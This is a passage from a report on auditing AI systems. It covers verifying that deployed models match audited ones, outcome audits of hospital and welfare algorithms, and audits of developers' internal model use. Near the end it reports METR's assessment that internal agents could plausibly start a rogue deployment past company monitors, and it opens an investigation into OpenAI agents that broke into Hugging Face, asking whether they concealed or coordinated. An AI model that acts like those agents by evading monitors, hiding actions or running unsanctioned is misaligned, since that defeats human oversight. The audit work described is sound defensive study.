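The auditor can also use decisions that the lender made before it knew about the audit, such as those recorded in letters that applicants from the second group kept. The auditor resubmits those applications and checks whether the new answers contradict the letters. If the lender alters 15 per cent of its answers for that group, resubmitting 20 applications gives a 1 − 0.85^20, or 96 per cent, chance of finding at least one contradiction. Measuring the gap from the letters alone would take a few hundred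 letters. But a lender that recognises the old applications can repeat its old decisions, so the auditor should mix them with invented applications and change details that don't affect the score, such as reference numbers.

### Comparing answers from the audited and public versions

An auditor can compare versions without the company's help, apart from access to the audited one:

1. Open ordinary customer accounts that the company can't connect with the audit.
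2. Choose prompts to which different models tend to give different answers, and include some close to the boundary of what the system refuses.
3. Send each prompt many times to the audited version and to the public one, with the same settings and during the same days.
4. Split the audited version's answers into two halves and compare them, to learn how much answers differ by chance.
5. Calculate the difference between the two versions' answers, then shuffle the labels "audited" and "public" a thousand times and recalculate it each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the versions probably differ.

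Requiring identical wording would be too strict, because an honest company would often fail. Language models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, and Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the results change with the software, the number of requests processed together and the order of the additions. These differences can change one word, which can then alter everything after it.

The comparison works best when the company has replaced the model completely. Suppose the audited version answers "yes" to some question 50 per cent of the time and a cheaper substitute 70 per cent. About 100 answers from each version give the auditor a good chance of noticing the difference. If the company diverts only one request in five to the substitute, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, and the auditor needs about 2,500 answers from each. The main study of the problem, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*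 by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), found that one such test fails when a provider sends 20 per cent of requests or fewer to a substitute, according to Song. An auditor is also unlikely to notice a rare difference, such as a filter for one chemical that only the audited version has.

An auditor with access to the weights can do much better. In TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a record of the model's internal numbers, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the same text through the known weights once and sees whether the numbers agree within a tolerance. DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, detects weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. Song objects that customers of a closed model have neither its weights nor its hidden prompts, but an auditor working on the company's premises could have both.

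### Fixing the evidence in advance

The hashes that auditors use to match images can also show whether a model or dataset has changed. Before the audit, the company hashes the weights, system prompt, filter settings and test logs, and gives the auditor the hashes. This is a cryptographic commitment, because the company can't feasibly produce a different file with the same hash later. An outsider could guess the contents of a short settings file by hashing every likely version, so the company adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals the number only to the auditor.

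The company has to commit to its records before the auditor chooses which to inspect. If it has committed to all 1,200 transcripts from the chemistry test, it can't alter the 200 that the auditor then picks without being detected. It can still keep the others private by using a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. The auditor needs only about 20 other hashes to check one record out of a million against that final hash.

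A commitment doesn't establish that a log was accurate when the company hashed it. To test the log's accuracy, the auditor can send 60 requests from ordinary accounts, keep copies of the answers, and look for them in the log. If the log omits 5 per cent of requests at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 60 will be missing. The auditor can also compare the copies with the log to see whether anyone has edited the stored text. For periods before these requests, the auditor can compare the log with records from another source, such as bills for computing time.

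### Attested hardware

A commitment also doesn't show which model is answering customers. Hardware attestation, which AVERI and Google used in their enclave trial, can provide part of that evidence. When the system starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. That software can then hash the weights before running them. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the audit.

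The method reduces throughput modestly. Song, again citing Cai and colleagues, gives a loss of 2.9 per cent for an Nvidia H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, and 15.4 per cent when it handles one at a time. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its keys and its internal software, and trust that the chip resists attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as power use. The method also works only on certain chips, which according to Song don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

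The company could also attest one group of machines and send most customers' requests to another. The auditor should therefore request attestations through ordinary customer accounts, and check that each one is tied to the reply that came with it.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof can link the audited model to the deployed one without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) described a way for a company to prove that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. If the company also proved that its customers' answers came from the same weights, it could not show the auditor a fair model while giving customers a biased one. The auditor should supply the test data, because a company could choose data that produces a flattering score and the proof would still be valid.

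The obstacle has been cost, particularly for large models. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the team describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights that doesn't reveal them.
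2. For each request, a program called the prover carries out the model's calculation in whole numbers, which give the same result on every machine.
3. The prover encodes the intermediate values so that one false value would disturb a large part of the encoding, and commits to the result.
4. It reveals a few positions that it could not predict when it made the commitment. Random masking keeps these from disclosing the weights.
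5. The customer or auditor checks those positions on an ordinary computer.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model from the ranking dispute. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier system to prove this model's output needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.

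Generating a proof for a model's reply still takes at least 70 times as much computing as running the model normally, so providers are unlikely to do it for every reply. An auditor needs proofs for far fewer replies. At 110 tokens a second, one chip could generate proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes.

Two other systems from November 2026 make different compromises. The overheads in the table use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

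| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, about 0.6 billion |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
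| What a proof covers | One token by default | Every token, how the model chose it, and where the reply stopped | A random sample of the calculation and the tokens |
| Designed to keep the weights secret | Yes | No | Yes |

Solberg, who built Sable, points out several limits of its rival, FlashProve. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the most probable next token after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. Chatbots usually choose at random among the more likely tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. If someone cuts a reply short, it still passes as a complete one.

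Another problem is that whole-number arithmetic can change a model's output. On two sets of text, FlashProve's version of the model differed from the 16-bit version in its most probable next token at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. For Sable the figure was 13.7 per cent. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or it would sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer.

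FlashProve-Next works with the provider's normal arithmetic instead, but it tolerates more deviation. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply undetected. The method would still expose a provider that sent whole requests to a cheaper model. Song suggests that, to save money, the provider commit to all its replies and then prove a random 1 per cent of them. If the provider had substituted the model in 300 replies, the chance that the sample missed them all would be about 5 per cent.

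Sable costs only about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, but its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. Solberg intends it for open models and for auditors.

FlashProve's security depends partly on mathematical proofs that a computer has checked. But Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's developers don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand, so an auditor who relies on FlashProve should find out whether anyone has.

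Even a perfect proof shows only that an answer came from the committed weights. Song describes an attack by Gong, Liu and Li (2026) in which a provider commits to a nominally large model but fills much of it with zeros, so that it does little computation. The auditor therefore has to run the safety tests on the committed model. The first version of FlashProve-Next also leaves out separate classifiers that screen a model's answers. Such a proof would not have settled the GPT-5.5 case, in which the safeguards' configuration was unverified. To verify it, the institute needed to compare the settings of the test system with those of the launch system.

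### When a finding should lapse

A match between versions holds only until someone changes one of them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every finding state the conditions on which it depends, and that it lapse automatically when one of them fails. New releases and serious incidents should trigger a review, while software watches for smaller changes in between. For the invented chatbot, the auditor might agree these terms with the company:

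| Change | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| New weights, including any further fine-tuning | Treats the finding as lapsed and repeats the full test |
| New system prompt, filter setting or routing rule | Suspends the finding and reruns a sample, including attacks that worked before; repeats the full test if the results differ |
| New tool, such as web search | Writes new tasks that use the tool, because the old ones can't reveal what it adds |
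| Serious incident or newly published jailbreak | Tests that route to failure within days |
| No known change for six months | Repeats the full test anyway |

The company has to report these changes, and the auditor needs a way to notice those it doesn't report. An automatic comparison of hashes detects any change to the listed files with almost no effort. It doesn't detect changes elsewhere, so the auditor also sends a daily set of prompts from an ordinary account. With the usual 5 per cent standard for ruling out chance, an unchanged system would cause a false alarm about every 20 days. A standard of 1 in 1,000 reduces this to about one every three years, but the auditor then needs more prompts a day to detect a change of the same size.

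The auditor should compare each day's answers with those from the original audit, because if a company relaxes its filter slightly every week, its answers might never differ much from the previous day's. If the company stops supplying hashes, the auditor can stand by the finding only up to the last date the hashes matched.

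## Examining the system in use: settings, logs and outcomes

Version checks can confirm that customers are using the audited model, but they don't show how people are affected when a hospital or welfare office acts on its output. That also depends on the cut-off the operator chose, the data the model receives and what staff do with its scores. The most informative audits of these effects are in medicine and welfare, where someone often finds out later whether the patient was ill or the claimant had broken a rule.

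### What to ask for

The auditor starts with records that the operator should already have:

- Settings: the cut-offs, system prompt, filters and connected tools, with the date of every change.
- Data feeds: which database supplies each input, how often it updates, and what the system does when a value is missing.
- Logs of use: each input and output with its time and model version, including requests that failed. For AI agents, the logs should also cover the actions they took.
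- Complaints, appeals and incidents, including those the operator rejected. A short list may only mean that people don't know the system exists, as with New York's hiring tools.
- Staff decisions: what people did after seeing each output, and their reasons when they overrode it.
- Outcomes: what then happened to those affected, including the people the system passed over.

Vadlamani and colleagues take six categories of monitoring from a report by the American standards agency NIST: function, operations, human interaction, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale effects. Settings and logs cover much of function and operations. The auditor needs records of decisions and outcomes to examine human interaction and large-scale effects, and another department may hold these under different case numbers. The auditor should check early that someone can join the two sets of records, because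 most of the analysis is impossible without a shared identifier.

### Outcome linking and other methods

In outcome linking, the auditor matches each past score to a later record of what happened to that person, then compares outcomes across groups for people who had the same score. The operator may know the outcome only for people the system selected. A welfare office learns little about claimants it never investigates, so a model that overlooks every violation by one group will look accurate for that group. The operator can correct for this by investigating a small random sample of people regardless of their scores. In Rotterdam, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, random checks found some violation among about 21 per cent of welfare recipients, while about half the people in the model's training data had one on record.

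A system can also change the outcome it predicts. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop the predicted illness, and the alert will look like a false alarm in the record. An operator can avoid this by running the model for a while and storing its scores without showing them to anyone.

The auditor can estimate the effect of being selected by comparing people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Patients at the 96.9th and 97.1st percentiles of the hospital score are nearly alike, but the hospital automatically flagged only those at the 97.1st for enrolment. If the two groups' health later diverges, the programme is the likely reason. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on patients far from the cut-off, and it fails if staff can adjust scores to move patients across it.

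Matched pairs isolate the effect of one input. For example, the auditor submits the same record twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compares the scores. This test misses discrimination through other inputs correlated with sex, such as part-time work. Changing one input can also produce contradictory records, such as a childless applicant with a child's school on file.

An auditor who can access a system only as a customer can use test accounts for the same purpose. For example, the auditor can run the same searches at the same time from two accounts with different stated ages and compare the advertisements they receive. The auditor needs several accounts of each kind to measure chance variation. Test accounts show how a platform treats invented users, and real users may see something different.

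Finally, the auditor has to watch staff at work. If caseworkers agree with a system's scores 90 per cent of the time, the scores may be good, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the files. The auditor can test this with a training exercise in which some caseworkers see the real score for an old case, some see an altered one and some see none. If their decisions follow the altered score, the human check is weaker than the operator believes.

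### The hospital score, checked against patients' health

The best-known example of linking scores to outcomes is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which examined the hospital score that used cost as a stand-in for need. The researchers worked with a hospital that used the score, and the hospital gave them the inputs, the scores and the patients' later records. Their sample covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, classified by self-reported race. They joined each year's score to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, and separately to insurance claims.

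They then tested calibration, which asks whether the same score means the same thing for both groups:

average health of White patients with score R = average health of Black patients with score R

The score passed this test for spending but not for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

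To estimate the consequences, the researchers simulated giving places held by healthier White patients to sicker Black patients below the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those qualifying for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation didn't measure how much anyone's health would have improved.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. This is an unusually good result for an outside audit, and the researchers achieved it without access to the model's code. But Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that the study named neither the product nor its maker, and that eight large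 insurers declined to comment. Patients elsewhere therefore could not learn from the study whether a hospital had ranked them with the same software.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A University of Michigan team published an outside validation in 2021. They could not see how Epic had built the model, but their hospital had stored the model's scores alongside patients' records.

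The team examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Three figures summarise this:

- Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert: 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33 per cent
- Specificity, the share of other stays with no alert: 29,775 ÷ 35,903 = 83 per cent
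- Prevalence, the share of all stays with sepsis: 2,552 ÷ 38,455 = 6.6 per cent

From these the auditor can calculate how many alerts were correct:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + ((1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))]

= (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)] ≈ 0.12

About one alert in eight was correct. A patient picked at random had a 6.6 per cent chance of sepsis, so an alert less than doubled the odds. The share of correct alerts depends on prevalence, so a vendor cannot promise the same figure to every customer. At a hospital with a prevalence of 2 per cent and the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 4 per cent of alerts would be correct.

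An alert is useful only if it adds to what doctors already know. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases. In a later test at two county emergency departments, the alerts gave a median of zero minutes' warning of sepsis.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. As with the hospital score, the dispute was over what the label measured. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, gives AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than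 chance, to 0.83, compared with the Michigan figure of 0.63.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the cut-off set at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the old version.

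That is a real improvement, but the details matter to a hospital thinking of buying it. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so copying another hospital's setting could be a serious mistake. The share of correct alerts also depends on what one counts. A patient whose score stays high for a day can set off dozens of alerts, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the scores at that stage. This excluded 30 per cent of the cases at the University of Michigan.

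Feedback was also a problem in the study, because its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alert can prompt doctors to order both, which could make a false alarm look like a success. The researchers found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the switch, which is reassuring. A silent trial would have been better, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. The study was not designed to find out whether the new version saves lives.

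By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan results.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people, and some investigations included home searches. Reporters at Lighthouse Reports spent two years requesting the model's code, file and training data. The city gave them the source code and, eventually, the model file. It refused to release the training data but sent a web file with charts of each variable, and the reporters found the real records, without names, in that file's code.

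The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on appearance. The reporters first compared the scores of real groups in the training data. They then made two copies of the dataset, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. They did the same for other characteristics, counting anyone who scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the original scores as flagged.

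With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the line. In the real data, parents' share of the high-risk group was nearly 1.7 times their share of the whole. When the reporters changed only parenthood, the ratio was 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things that parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship. Deleting the question about children would therefore have left most of the gap in place. Combinations of characteristics had the largest effects. An invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

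Some of this may have come from having too little data on young people. Age affected the score more than any other input, and being younger raised it, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size as the training data would have included about 880.

The city withheld the results of the investigations, so the reporters could not tell whether high-scoring women were more or less likely than high-scoring men to have broken a rule. They established what affected the model's scores, but not how often it flagged people who had broken no rule. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than random selection, which suggests that this happened often. If random checks found violations in 21 per cent of cases, the model's rate would be about 32 per cent, and about two in three investigations would find nothing.

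Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It later decided that Dutch language skills are an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and was working on a new model but declined to share the details. The city had put the old model on hold in mid-2021, more than a year before it agreed to hand it over in autumn 2022. These dates don't support the claim in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that the investigation forced the city to suspend the system.

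### Amsterdam: fair in testing, unfair in the pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to screen new welfare applications and choose which ones investigators should review. It used 15 inputs and left out sex, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and the consultancy Deloitte, and tested the model for bias before using it on anyone. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project throughout.

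For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the reporters received the model and its code, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. The reporters wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned counts of right and wrong flags for eight characteristics, so the reporters had to trust the city's results. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test cases, and some of its new figures differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain. Other public bodies could use the same method if they keep a fixed list of the cases in each set.

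The first model gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By three of these measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and by the second it was harder on Dutch ones. The city chose the third, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a defensible choice, but it has a consequence that is easy to miss. The last two rows imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants:

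13.7% = 53% × 25.9%, and 17.7% = 40.3% × 43.9%

The city would have to cut the last rate from 43.9 to 34 per cent to bring the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7 per cent. The model would then be fair by the city's measure, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still be more likely to face investigation than a Dutch one. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure.

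The city corrected the model by reweighting, or counting some training cases more heavily than others. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the rest, and it did the reverse among applicants with nothing to investigate. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city listed its bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach.

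The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

The excess of investigations is the easier part to explain, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of real applicants. A model might catch 60 per cent of problem cases and wrongly flag 30 per cent of the others. By the sepsis formula, two-thirds of its flags would be right if half of all cases were problems, but only 13 per cent would be right if 7 per cent of cases were. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low and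 that the city could easily have raised it.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but it does not explain the change between the sexes well, because the city had not tried to correct that gap and the reweighted model was still biased against men before the pilot. Something else probably changed as well. The earlier tests used applications from 2021 and 2022, and the people who applied in summer 2023 may have differed from those earlier applicants. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences.

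Chance could account for part of it. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, there would be only about 80 wrongful flags for each sex. A ratio of 1.22 would then have a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The original checks had shown that one measure was roughly equal, for nationality, in one set of past applications, which was not strong evidence about other groups or later applicants. The city had not checked parents, and reweighting made the model less fair to them.

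Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also tested and found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping was reasonable because the model had not met its aims and mistakes could delay people's payments. But stopping did nothing about the caseworkers' bias, and by 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also reviewed the pilot applications. Pulitzer Center says they did. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them, which would have left the city with no comparison from the same period. Any future pilot should send a random share of cases through the old process.

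### Faults between components

Rotterdam recorded the language each recipient spoke as a numerical code. Many had the code 0, and the city admitted that it didn't know what this meant. The model used the code anyway, and people with a 0 were over-represented in the high-risk group. A test of the database or the model alone could easily miss such a fault, because it arises from how the model uses the data.

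Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that examine these connections. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58. The documents place the connections between the parts of one system, between a system and the people and workplace around it, or between one AI system and another. For a list of typical faults, the review had to borrow from aerospace, where inspectors have checked such connections since the 1960s:

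- Steps happen in the wrong order. A hospital model might score a patient before the blood results arrive.
- A change to one part uses up another's safety margin. A new data feed might slow a system until its alerts come too late.
- The system fails to warn the right person of a fault, so staff go on trusting a score that stopped updating yesterday.
- An unforeseen input produces an unforeseen output, as the code 0 did.

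Few of the 58 AI audit documents directly assess whether parts are compatible (six), whether a process has everything it needs (five) or whether someone has clear authority over the result (four). Nearly two-thirds propose a method without applying an existing one. Some are presented as system audits but measure only the model's accuracy. A minority cover general-purpose models, and hardly any of those trace a fault from the company that built the model to the organisation using it.

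Outside vendors take part in only 15 of the 58, and they assist with those audits rather than lead them. This is a weakness, because a hospital or a city often can't explain an input that its supplier designed. The figure covers mostly academic publications found in late 2024, so companies may do more of this work than it suggests. But Davis and colleagues are probably right that access is the main obstacle. An operator has the most power to secure a vendor's help before signing the contract, so it should make co-operation with auditors a condition of buying.

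An auditor can find many such faults without special tools by following twenty real cases from the original form to the final decision and comparing the values at every handover. The auditor can also cut off one data feed on a test copy of the system and measure how long anyone takes to notice.

### Large platforms and the Digital Services Act

A hospital can examine its own records, but only a social network has records of what its recommendation system showed to millions of people. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a legal way to obtain some of this data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

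Under Article 40 of the Act, qualifying researchers can obtain a platform's public data, such as posts and view counts, in a form suited to analysis. They may work for a non-profit group instead of a university. Since 29 October 2025, researchers can also apply for data that the public can't see. The Commission's rules give examples that would be valuable in an audit: what individual users saw and clicked on, the data behind personalised recommendations, records of content moderation, and the results of experiments that tested a feature on some users.

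To get non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A commercial auditor working for a client would not qualify. The project must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

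Platforms have resisted even the simpler duty to share public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Auditors can therefore still use test accounts to gather data when a platform refuses access, and to check the data it does supply.

The Act also requires each of these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each legal duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that receives recommendations has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it won't. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, so the public can now read an outside firm's conclusion on each duty and the company's reply.

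These audits examine compliance, which an auditor can check without measuring effects on users. For example, the Act requires a platform to assess the risk that its recommendations harm children. An auditor can confirm that the platform did this diligently without measuring what any child saw. Researchers with access to viewing records could check whether the assessment was right.

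## Examining the company: records, staff and internal use of models

An AI developer can do harm before it releases a model, because its staff use new models before customers get them, and use some that customers never get. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were part of an internal test at OpenAI, and about 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor could have tested every product OpenAI sold that month and still missed that model.

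An auditor of an AI developer has to examine the company as well as its products. In 2026, METR did this through a survey of four companies, a six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic.

### What a test of the product leaves out

Some models inside a company may be more capable than anything it sells, as Anthropic's "Model 2" appeared to be. Staff can run many copies at once, connect them to the company's own code and computers, and leave off the filters that customers get. There can be good reasons to leave off safeguards. In July, OpenAI switched off its usual ones so that its cybersecurity tests would show everything the models could do, as a careful tester should. But this meant the riskiest version of the system existed only inside the company.

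To find such risks, the auditor can ask for:

- Internal models: a list of every model that staff can run, including research prototypes, with who uses each one, what it can reach and who monitors it.
- Computing power: how much the company has and which projects use it.
- Incidents: every alert and its outcome, including those that staff closed without acting.
- Release decisions: minutes and test results, with the dates of both. The auditor should also ask who decides that staff may start using a new model, since a company may have no formal procedure for that.
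- Security: who can copy the weights, what internal agents have permission to do, and what happened when someone last tried to get past the controls.
- Staff: a full list of employees and their roles, from which the auditor can choose people to interview.

Records of computing power can reveal projects that nobody mentioned. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its list of jobs accounts for 68 million. The other 4 million may be idle time, but at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, they would be enough for about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is more than half the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The auditor can use electricity readings to check whether the chips were idle, because idle chips use much less power than busy ones.

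It is harder to check what the computing was for. If the company says it devotes a fifth of its computing power to safety, the auditor has to find out what it counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. The auditor should settle the definition before seeing the totals, just as a tester should set the threshold before seeing the results.

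An auditor can learn about unwritten practices through interviews. The auditor should interview staff without their managers present, put the same question to several people separately, and include the junior staff who answer alerts at night. If the safety team says it can stop any training run, but three engineers who manage the runs have never heard of this power, the auditor has found a discrepancy that would not appear in the policy documents. Staff may still hold back, particularly if they own shares in the company, so the auditor should check important answers against records.

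Apollo Research accepts that developers know more about their own training runs than outside auditors can feasibly learn. But it argues that recognising when a model is scheming takes different skills from building the model, and that an outside group can spread the cost of those skills over several companies. This requires outside reviews to become normal practice, and a group that works with only one developer has no others to compare it with.

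### Four companies at once: the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. METR would assess each company as a whole, then combine the results into a public report on the industry. It published the first such report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May 2026. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

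Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with the raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR then followed the same procedure with all four:

1. It wrote a private report for each company.
2. The company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
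3. METR wrote a joint public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (the harmful actions the agents are capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards).

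METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development.

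The report says "plausibly" and doesn't claim that such a deployment had happened. Separating means, motive and opportunity is useful because each calls for different evidence. An outsider can learn a fair amount about means and motive by testing public models, but opportunity depends on what the company's monitors would notice, which nobody can find out by chatting with a model. At Anthropic, METR could also draw on a red-team exercise that someone on Anthropic's staff had separately set up against the company's monitoring of its agents.

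METR let each company leave without a public announcement until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company started the process and dropped out. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the report will make the industry look safer than it is. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

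METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. That may have been a condition of their taking part, but it makes the report less useful to anyone making a decision about one of them. A regulator that reads "internal agents plausibly could" can't tell whether Meta or Google has the weakest safeguards. A later assessment could keep the joint report and add a short public conclusion on each company.

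### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident while its own staff were still trying to understand it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company announced that its agents were responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

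OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

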